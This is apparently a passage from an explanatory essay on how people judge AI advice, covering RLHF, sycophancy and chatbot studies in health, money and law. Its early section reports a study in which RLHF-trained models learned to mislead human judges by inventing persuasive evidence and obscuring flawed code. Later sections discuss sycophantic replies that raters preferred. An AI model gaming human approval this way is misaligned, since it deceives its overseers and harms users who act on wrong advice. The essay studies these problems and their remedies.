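In one task, the model answered a question about a long text by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who could consult the text and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could write tests and run the code.

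For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model on judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgments of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. They chose easy tests because the students mostly relied on simple ones.

| Training | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
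|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. For programs, approval and mistaken judgments rose by almost the same amount. Approving one more wrong program raises both figures, while approving one more correct program raises approval but lowers mistakes. So if the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals were of wrong programs.

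After training, the models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more persuasive evidence. Their programs became harder to read. One program passed all four tests a student wrote for it but only 26.8% of the full set.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may explain much of Wen and colleagues' results. They point out that in the reading task, the preference model was given the question, the options and the argument but not the text, so it had no good way to reward correct answers. The training inputs that Wen and colleagues list don't include the text either. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute the general idea that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to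 mislead people.

The study is therefore weak evidence that normal RLHF teaches models to mislead. But the bugs don't change how people judged the answers. After the model was trained, readers who had the text and earned twice as much for a correct judgment still approved 65% to 70% of the wrong answers. Training the next model on their approval would have rewarded most of those errors.

### Signals other than approval

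The worked example assumed that approval was the advisor's only source of reward. OpenAI's list of signals shows that this isn't how developers train current models, and Sharma and colleagues write that developers also use artificial examples based on written principles. Human feedback still has a central role, however. Suppose a developer adds a reward of *k* points for each unit of quality, from a source that can measure it. The better answer then scores higher if

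0.2 + k > 0.8

which means that *k* must be greater than 0.6. A strong enough check on quality can outweigh the raters' preference for manner, but if the developer gives approval more weight, the check has to become stronger too. OpenAI's description of the April update, in which new signals weakened the main one, fits this pattern.

Answers are easiest to check when a computer can mark them, as it can for many programs and mathematical problems. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness. The models' answers became more accurate, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less than it did after the other training. Yet total approval rose only slightly or even fell, so a developer who looked only at approval could have missed the improvement. On the reading task, the model learned to choose better answers but not to explain them well, so its readers were often unsure.

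No computer can mark advice about a friendship in the same way, so a developer might ask experts to rate it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to rate replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. The raters did not know who had written each reply. They ranked replies from both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 above the most popular human replies.

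The raters scored GPT-4o above GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better, so the raters could evidently notice that a reply was sycophantic and still prefer it. In a second study, revising replies with experts' guidance made them less sycophantic but didn't consistently make raters prefer them. Kumar and colleagues concede that the people they call experts may not technically be experts. They also didn't follow up with the people who had asked for advice, so GPT-4o's replies may really have been better.

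Developers can also test for sycophancy directly, for example with the Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used. A model that sides with a writer whom readers judged to be in the wrong is probably being sycophantic. But a model that criticised everyone would get a perfect score on these posts, so the test also needs a matching set of disputes in which the user was right.

OpenAI describes the safety tests for its major releases in public documents called system cards. A low sycophancy score in a system card would be evidence that the developer had limited sycophancy, but not that users had stopped rewarding it. If users still prefer agreement, the developer has to counteract their ratings in every update.

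### How often does better advice please less?

The evidence that ratings favour worse advice comes mainly from disputes in which users would rather not hear that they were wrong. For these disputes, ρ in the formula is probably well below zero.

On many factual questions, users have less reason to prefer one answer to another. Someone who asks whether a computer needs a second antivirus program probably doesn't mind which answer is true. For questions like this, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that users don't lower their ratings for errors they can't see. Ratings in the investment study differed little between the advisors, and the models that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness gained little or no approval. People do penalise errors they recognise, as they did with the false heartburn answer in the survey of medical chatbots.

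Factual questions can also resemble disputes if the user already has an opinion. An advisor that confirms a mistaken belief may then please the user more than one that corrects it, and the user is unlikely to notice the error. None of these studies measured how often this happens in ordinary use. A developer could find out by having specialists check the accuracy of a random sample of rated answers without seeing the ratings. The developer could then compare the ratings of right and wrong answers, separately for users who had stated an opinion and those who had not.

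## What this means for health, money and legal decisions

In February, 49% of American adults used AI chatbots and one in five got medical advice from them, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people. A second Pew survey, of 3,488 people in June, asked about eight health purposes, such as understanding lab results (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one. Of those who did, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. A quarter of all respondents used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

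Neither report gives figures for money or law. The British consumer organisation Which? asked about both in a September 2025 survey of 4,189 adults, which Laughlin describes in *Can you trust AI?*. One in five AI users always or often relied on AI for medical advice, one in six for financial advice and just over one in ten for legal advice.

### Equal ratings, unequal harm

Suppose that 1,000 people each ask an advisor one important question. If the advisor is wrong with probability *e*, and people follow wrong advice with probability *f*, the number of people it misleads is

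1,000 × e × f

In Shaw and Nave's study, people solving puzzles followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. At that rate, an advisor that is wrong in 5% of cases would mislead about 40 of every 1,000 people it advises, and one that is wrong in 20% would mislead about 160.

The two advisors could still get nearly the same ratings. Suppose half of the misled users discover the mistake, and each of them lowers their rating by two points on a 7-point scale. The average ratings would then differ by 0.12 points. The investment study had a good chance of detecting only differences at least about five times as large.

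Real users may be more careful than people solving puzzles. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About 48% of those users said they had followed the advice, and 19% said they had cross-checked it. The 48% covers both right and wrong advice, but if people follow wrong advice at that rate, the two advisors would mislead 24 and 96 people. The ratio stays at four to one unless people follow one advisor's errors more readily than the other's.

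What people would have done without the advisor matters more. If they would have been wrong with probability *w* on their own, and they follow right and wrong advice equally often, then

share of wrong decisions = f × e + (1 − f) × w

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 people (f = 80%) | No advisor | Advisor wrong 5% of the time | Advisor wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrong 10% of the time alone | 100 | 60 | 180 |
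| People wrong 30% of the time alone | 300 | 100 | 220 |

Whatever the value of *f*, the advisor helps if it is wrong less often than its users would have been without it. The same advisor can therefore help novices but harm people who know the subject. This count also gives all errors equal weight, even though a missed emergency can be fatal and a needless appointment only wastes an afternoon.

### When the public asks about symptoms

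An advisor's error rate also depends on who is asking. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford showed this in a randomised trial (preprint 2025; *Nature Medicine* 2026). Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R. A control group used their usual sources, mainly web searches.

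The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The results below come from a Reuters story that Newsmax (2026) published as *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice*.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The second row matters more for safety than the larger fall from 95% to 34%, because someone who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to have named the condition. On that measure, the models alone were wrong 44% of the time, and the error rate was about 12 percentage points higher when people used them, so better conversations would have solved only the smaller part of the problem.

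According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, which reprints a New York Times article, about half of the mistakes appeared to result from users leaving out details or choosing them poorly. One participant mentioned "severe stomach pains" but omitted details such as where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones.

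Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the one who reported the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital. It advised the other, who called the headache "terrible", to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked how bad the headache was and how suddenly it began, and Bean argues that chatbots should ask such questions too. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had retired the model in the trial and that, by its own figures, its current models ask follow-up questions about six times as often.

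The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a third problem. The models often mixed good and bad suggestions in one reply, and participants struggled to tell them apart. That is harder than accepting or rejecting a single answer, which is the choice people had in most of the experiments on advice.

Participants described invented illnesses. A person in real pain knows where it hurts without reading it in a written scenario, but may also be frightened or confused. The trial can't show which effect is larger.

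### A test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and tested each in 16 variants, varying details such as the patient's race or whether other people played down the symptoms. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of its responses to emergencies.

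The AI did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes. But Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes an asthma case in which the AI mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation, yet advised the patient to wait. Only a reader who knew what those signs meant could have recognized them as evidence against waiting.

In borderline cases, the chatbot was also more likely to recommend less urgent care when family or friends had played down the symptoms. NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* gives an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. That would raise a 10% chance of a less urgent recommendation to about 57%. This is a problem because the people who most need a second opinion may be those whose families have told them not to worry.

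The 52% figure is less reliable than it sounds. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced it to 33 of 64 responses. Only four of the 60 descriptions had immediate emergency care as their sole acceptable answer, and they covered two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). In the standard versions of these four, ChatGPT Health made one mistake. Six other models made 8 mistakes in 48 responses, all on the same asthma description.

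The original test also made the chatbot choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested three models on an asthma case of their own, the models chose the emergency letter in 0% to 24% of trials, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. On the four emergencies from the original test, however, 50% of the free-text answers were scored as not urgent enough, compared with 17% of the letter answers. All of the free-text answers marked down this way recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as less urgent than going to the emergency department immediately.

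The results for all 60 standard descriptions are more reliable. ChatGPT Health's recommendation fell within the acceptable range for 80% of them, and the six other models averaged 82%. ChatGPT Health's 20% error rate is close to that of the worse advisor in the calculation above, although some of its errors were recommendations to see a doctor too soon rather than too late.

### Mistakes about money and law

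In the nearest equivalent for money and law, Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions in September 2025, and its experts marked the answers for accuracy, usefulness and other qualities. One question asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, but the actual allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and advised on investing the full £25,000, while three other tools corrected it.

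A user who thought the higher allowance was correct would have had no reason to doubt the answer, because the error was their own. Other mistakes required specialist knowledge to spot. Google's Gemini recommended withholding money from a builder who had done bad work. The experts warned that this could put the customer in breach of contract and weaken any later claim.

ChatGPT got the second-lowest score of the six, although nearly half of the AI users in the survey used it. This suggests that popularity is a poor guide to quality, but not necessarily that users misjudge ChatGPT's advice, since they may choose a chatbot because it is familiar or free. About half of AI users, and two thirds of frequent users, trusted the information to a great or reasonable extent. Frequent users may have learned that the tools are reliable, or people who already trusted AI may use it more.

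### Clients misjudge human advisors too

Human advice is also a credence good, and clients can badly misjudge its quality. In 2012 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the financial regulator, published a shadow-shopping study in which specialists assessed the retirement advice that real clients had received from financial advisors. The specialists rated 39% of the 64 examples poor and only two good, but 86% of the clients thought they had received good advice.

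The clients' high average rating shows that satisfaction is not evidence of good advice, even when the advisor is licensed and the client's own pension is at stake. It doesn't show that clients rated good and poor advice alike, which the study could hardly have tested with only two examples of good advice.

In *First Impressions Matter*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) asked participants to choose between advisors who gave conflicting advice on several financial topics. Advisors who started with good advice on an easy topic made a favourable impression, and participants were then more likely to follow their bad advice on a harder one. Chatbots can gain trust the same way from users who start with easy questions, even if no one intends it.

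### What changes when the advisor is a chatbot

A human advisor sees a limited number of clients, whereas OpenAI has said that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). Mount Sinai's press release gives the same figure for ChatGPT Health, apparently by mistake.

When an AI advisor has many users, it matters whether they all receive the same errors. Suppose 1,000 people put the same question to 1,000 human advisors, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. If people follow 80% of the wrong answers, about 40 of them will be misled, and the number will rarely be far from that. If they all ask one chatbot that gives everyone the same answer and has the same 5% chance of being wrong, the average is still 40, but there is a 95% chance that nobody is misled and a 5% chance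 that 800 people are.

Real advisors fall between these extremes. In the Oxford trial, the same model sometimes gave different answers to the same problem, and human advisors trained in the same way can share mistaken beliefs. Still, shared errors make it harder for users to protect each other, because someone who checks a chatbot's answer with a friend learns little if the friend used the same chatbot. But a developer who finds a shared error can correct it for everyone, which no profession can do for its members' mistakes.

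Chatbots also differ from human advisors in price and licensing. Ross, So and Lo (2026) note in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* that many households can't afford a financial advisor, and that advisors have biases and conflicts of interest of their own. Many chatbots are free or cheap. But doctors, lawyers and financial advisors usually need a licence, which sets a minimum standard and which a regulator can revoke. A client who can't judge an advisor can at least look for a licence, although the Australian results suggest that it guarantees less than clients assume. Chatbots have no licence, and the Which? researchers were surprised by how seldom the AI tools told users with legal or financial questions to consult a professional.

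### People who would otherwise have no advice

The case for chatbots is strongest for people who can't get other advice. Their *w* in the formula above may be high, so even a mediocre advisor can help them. In Pew's June survey, 22% of adults said they used chatbots for health information because it cost little or nothing, and 18% because they were uncomfortable talking about the subject. PBS reports signs that some Americans use AI because they struggle to get professional care.

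But chatbots don't mainly serve people with the least access to doctors. In the Pew survey, 48% of upper-income adults used them for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. Most people who can use a chatbot can also search the web. The control group in the Oxford trial did that and made decisions as good as those of the chatbot users.

Results were more encouraging for a platform designed to assess symptoms. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which patients were less uncertain after using the platform and made more appropriate use of health services. A dedicated platform can control which questions it asks, so its success may not carry over to a general chatbot that leaves the user to decide what to mention.

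Ross and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can correct beliefs that cost people money. Participants rated their agreement with ten common financial misconceptions from −100 to 100. Each then discussed the one they held most strongly with GPT-4o, which was told to change their mind and given an explanation based on finance professors' reasoning. In the first study, agreement fell by about 30 points more than it did for neutral statements, and the change persisted ten days later.

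The second study compared this corrective chatbot with three alternatives.

| What participants did | Change in agreement, compared with an unrelated task |
|---|---|
| Talked with a chatbot instructed to correct them | −49 points |
| Discussed the belief with a chatbot that had no such instruction | +2 points (not significant) |
| Wrote down their own reasons for the belief | +1 point (not significant) |

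The uninstructed chatbot also made some people surer of their misconception. Belief grew stronger by at least five points in 27.6% of people after this chatbot's response, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. It helps to explain this that GPT-4o's responses were inconsistent, sometimes agreeing and sometimes disagreeing with the same misconceptions when the researchers asked about them repeatedly.

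Only the corrective chatbot held a conversation over several turns, so the gap may reflect the amount of discussion as well as the instruction. The researchers also dropped people who didn't stay on topic, but only from the corrective group, where they kept 76% of participants, compared with 95% to 99% in the others. The people they dropped may have been the hardest to persuade, so 49 points is probably too high, although the effect is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it. The outcome was also a stated belief, and nobody checked whether participants went on to invest differently.

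Even taken at face value, the gains depended on someone already knowing which belief was false. People who found the chatbot more credible changed their minds more, and those with less financial knowledge tended to find it more credible. That helps them when the chatbot is right, but the same credibility might make a chatbot more persuasive when it argues for a misconception, as it did for the chatbot that promoted the worse index fund in Greubel and colleagues' experiment.

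Chatbots may also have an advantage because people tell them more. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by So and colleagues in which participants considered human advisors more competent but were less willing to tell them about embarrassing problems such as frivolous spending. An advisor who knows all the relevant details can give better advice. Missing details caused many of the errors in the Oxford trial, but participants left them out because they didn't know which ones mattered. They had nothing to be embarrassed about, so a less judgmental listener wouldn't have helped.

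### Fewer errors that are harder to catch

Models are becoming more accurate, which should reduce the total harm. If people follow 80% of the wrong advice they get, an advisor with a 20% error rate misleads 160 people per 1,000, and one with a 5% error rate misleads 40. Even if people followed all of the more accurate advisor's wrong advice, it would mislead only 50.

People may well catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Better models may stop making the crude mistakes that users recognise, such as the claim that heartburn is never dangerous, while still making subtle ones. Users also have less reason to check a more accurate advisor. Someone who checks every answer finds an error in one of every five answers from the less accurate advisor and one of every 20 from the more accurate one, so a sensible person might check the second less often. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment,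 students who had seen an advisor proved right four times were more likely to abandon a right answer on its advice.

Users also cannot count on the advisor to flag its rare mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 responses in which chatbots underestimated a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23, and in 95.6% of responses overall.

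No one has tested whether people catch a smaller share of a better model's errors. None of these experiments gave the same people advice from an older and a newer model and compared how many of each model's mistakes they caught. The evidence comes from separate studies, and most of it concerns puzzles or invented patients.

Greater accuracy could also change how many people rely on chatbots. If four times as many people acted on the more accurate advisor's answers, it would again mislead 160 people. Whether that would be a loss depends on what the new users did before. Those who used to guess would probably make fewer mistakes, but those who used to ask a good doctor might make more.

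## What helps people tell, and what does not

A remedy can reduce misplaced trust and still do no good. Suppose a warning makes someone follow 60% of all advice instead of 80%. They follow fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and D stays at zero. With an advisor that is right on 90 of 100 two-option questions, their score falls from 74 to 58.

Many remedies work by putting a flag of some kind on doubtful answers. Suppose a user can't otherwise tell right answers from wrong ones, and follows unflagged answers at rate *u* and flagged ones at rate *v*. Then

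D = (u − v) × [P(flag | wrong) − P(flag | right)]

How much a flag helps depends on how much the user heeds it and how well it picks out errors. If every answer carries the same flag, it can't help users tell which answers are wrong, however seriously they take it.

### Checking claims and asking a second source

In Liao and Sundar's experiment, people who pressed a button to verify health claims trusted the claims less, but all the claims were false. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, also observed how people respond when they check right answers. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Half of the answers had three clickable sources,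 which were real and mostly accurate even when the answer was wrong.

Participants opened a source in only 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of them never opened one.

| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a source | 81.7% | 63.0% | 0.19 |
| Had sources but opened none | 74.8% | 75.8% | −0.01 |
| Had no sources | 72.7% | 80.5% | −0.08 |

D is negative in the last row because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answers sounded more plausible than the true ones. People who opened a source did better, but they may have been more careful to begin with. They still followed 63% of the wrong answers, and they spent about twice as long on each question (2.1 minutes versus 1.1).

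None of the experiments described here tests the effect of asking a second advisor, but the formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose two advisors are each right on 80% of two-option questions, and the user treats a disagreement as a sign that the first advisor may be wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the second advisor will contradict 80% of the first one's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, a difference of 0.6. If the second advisor repeats 60% of the first one's errors, it will contradict 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, a difference of 0.3.

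A second source is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two chatbots trained on similar text probably share many errors. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax-free allowance would do better to check the answer on the tax authority's website than to ask another chatbot.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make themselves think again before settling on a diagnosis. Psychologists call these *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, before chatbots were in common use.

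The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and had to replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. The others had one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they saw it only if they clicked a button.

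| Picking the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people follow wrong advice 16 percentage points less often. The table doesn't give its effect on right advice, but we can estimate it roughly, since the AI was wrong on three of every 12 scored questions. The overall figures imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its advice at once, and about 67% with forcing. D therefore rose from about 0.08 to 0.19, so people became more selective as well as a little more reluctant to follow the AI. They still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

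The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a forced wait may help as much as answering first. The benefit of forcing was less clear on the full task, which included choosing the replacement. There, people followed 26% of the AI's wrong suggestions with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people's success on the full task rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%. But the two groups improved almost equally at picking the ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so whether the warning holds depends on the measure.

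*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a later test with 400 people and advice from GPT-4o. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment shows what other measures add to that step. One group saw ordinary advice, a second saw the same advice with a disclaimer, a third saw advice with the model's less probable words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table covers only logic questions from the American law school admission test, and only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

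| Advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.10 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.27 |
| With improbable words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.14 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.21 |

Highlighting made people reject more advice of both kinds. This may be partly because a word's probability reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. For example, a model can split probability between "large" and "big" even when its answer is correct.

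The disclaimer produced the only statistically significant improvement in the paper's own measure, the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice (p = 0.04). This was one of 12 such comparisons, so it could easily be a chance result. If the effect is real, the disclaimer must have made people read more carefully, because a disclaimer on every answer can't show which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, cites the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That fits the other half of the experiment, where people estimated how many objects were in a picture and the disclaimer brought no reliable improvement.

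In the estimation task, requiring people to do the last step of the calculation themselves mostly lowered their trust. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. D, the difference between the two shares, rose from 0.06 to 0.10.

The kind of thinking that a design prompts may matter more than the amount. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, though people found it more helpful. Asking both kinds of question gave no extra benefit. *Is That Clear?* (2026) mentions earlier work in which people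 got better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an AI's answer. That improvement is closer to a gain in D than a fall in overreliance is.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most users won't set themselves exercises before reading a chatbot's answer, so what the designer shows them matters a lot. Kim and colleagues also varied whether Theta gave reasons. Every participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each of the four forms.

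| Form of the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones (p = 0.002 for the difference between the two effects). Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers, perhaps because people who have read a satisfying explanation feel less need to look further.

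The form with the highest D is not always the best to use. In this experiment, people with sources alone answered 73.4% of questions correctly when Theta was right and 31.8% when it was wrong. With both sources and an explanation, the figures were 79.9% and 23.1%. If those rates held for other advisors, adding the explanation would help whenever the advisor was right more than 57% of the time. With an advisor that is right 90% of the time, people would score about 74% with both and 69% with sources alone.

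The sources in the experiment were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues note that chatbots often cite pages that don't support their statements, and sometimes invent them. Several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Bad sources could therefore raise trust in wrong answers, particularly among the majority who never open the links.

Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed 69.7% of the answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. Only three questions had such contradictions, and they may have differed in other ways. Software that highlighted contradictions might help, but it would miss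 errors with consistent explanations.

### Stated doubt and withheld advice

An advisor can also say when it is unsure of an answer. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on an answer that begins with something like "I'm not sure". Results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that whether this raises D depends on how well the advisor's expressed doubt matches its errors.

The small GPT-4o model in that research had an AUC of 0.78. If its confidence is roughly normally distributed, a cut-off that flags 60% of its wrong answers will also flag about 20% of its right ones. For a user who follows 80% of unflagged answers and 40% of flagged ones, the formula then gives a D of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This is better than zero, but the user would still follow 56% of the wrong answers.

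More drastically, the advisor can give no answer when it is likely to be wrong. The user then has fewer errors to catch but gets no help with the hardest questions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes withholds advice on personal finance. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they got, apparently because they had less of it to weigh up. Those who considered themselves non-experts tended to accept less.

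The researchers withheld advice at random and ensured that all of it was sound, to isolate people's reactions to the policy. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about D. But it suggests a drawback, since the people who accepted less advice were probably those who most needed help.

### Telling users how accurate the advisor is

People who can't work out an advisor's accuracy could be told what it is. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 545 Americans, using transcripts of a 1950s television show, *To Tell the Truth*. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two were lying.

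Each participant read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each one and could keep their own or switch. They earned $3 if their final guess on a randomly chosen transcript was right. The AI, based on GPT-4, was right on 56% of the full set of 132 transcripts, but the researchers selected groups of five on which it was right once, twice or three times, so its accuracy was 20%, 40% or 60%. Half of the participants learned that accuracy before making their final choice. The first column of percentages below is approximate because it comes from subtracting published changes from the final scores.

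| Advisor | First guess right | Switched to the AI's guess | Final guess right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% accurate, hidden | 31% | 22% | 26% |
| 20% accurate, disclosed | 25% | 14% | 25% |
| 40% accurate, hidden | 40% | 24% | 38% |
| 40% accurate, disclosed | 42% | 17% | 44% |
| 60% accurate, hidden | 38% | 25% | 48% |
| 60% accurate, disclosed | 36% | 23% | 46% |

When the advisors' accuracy was hidden, people switched to the advisor's answer about equally often whichever advisor they had. On average, they expected each advisor to get three of the five right. The worst advisor made them less accurate than they had been alone. Disclosing each advisor's accuracy made people switch less often to the answers of the two weaker advisors and removed this loss of accuracy.

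People with the worst advisor ended up about equally accurate whether or not they knew its record (26% and 25%). But the group that didn't know happened to start with more correct guesses, so switching could turn more of its answers wrong. The fall in switching, from 22% to 14%, is better evidence that disclosure worked.

People who knew their advisor's accuracy used that information only moderately well. When the advisor was right 20% of the time, worse than the 33% expected from picking a contestant at random, they still switched to its guess on 14% of the transcripts. With the best advisor, they were right 46% of the time, but would have been right 60% of the time if they had taken its every guess. One likely reason is that they overestimated their own accuracy, which they needed to compare with the advisor's. Their average confidence in their own guesses was about 60%, but fewer than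 40% of those guesses were right.

Disclosure helps people tell advisors apart, but they can't tell from it which answers are wrong. The disclosed figure was more precise than any a chatbot's user could get, because it described the exact five transcripts participants had in front of them. A chatbot's average accuracy on medical questions may be a poor guide to its accuracy on a question about one person's rash.

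### Independent tests

Somebody has to measure an advisor's accuracy before anyone can disclose it. Even with clear feedback, a user would need to ask each advisor about 435 questions to tell one that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. Few users could ask that many, but a testing body with an answer key could run the test once for everybody, as Which? did on a small scale with 40 questions.

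The main objection to relying on test scores is that they may not predict how good the advice is in conversation. In the Oxford trial, the models did much better alone than people did with their help. Bean, Mahdi and colleagues also found that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how the models would fail with real people. In their work on ChatGPT Health, Fraile Navarro and colleagues report that even the format of an answer can change the measured error rate.

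This is a strong objection to exam-style tests, but the Oxford trial is an independent test that avoids it. Testers can recruit members of the public, let them describe the symptoms in their own words, and score the decisions they reach. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a developer may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. Cheaper tests can still help rule advisors out, because a model that gives bad advice when it has all the facts is unlikely to do better when a user leaves some out.

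### Legal duties

The law can also make someone other than the user responsible for the quality of the advice. The European Union's MiFID II investment rules require a firm that gives personal investment advice to ask about the client's knowledge, finances, goals and tolerance for risk, and to recommend only what suits them. The firm remains responsible for this assessment even if it uses an automated system. In the investment study by Takayanagi and colleagues, the advisor often misunderstood what the investor wanted, but participants still rated it highly. Under a suitability duty, the firm would be responsible for that misunderstanding whether or not the client noticed it. But the duty applies to investment firms, and someone who asks a general chatbot which shares to buy usually isn't the client of one.

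Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 489, has forbidden developers and operators of AI systems to use titles or phrases that imply a licensed professional is giving health advice. Professional licensing boards can enforce the ban. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, the word "doctor" raised trust in some answers. The law removes this kind of misleading sign of quality, but it doesn't require the advice to be right.

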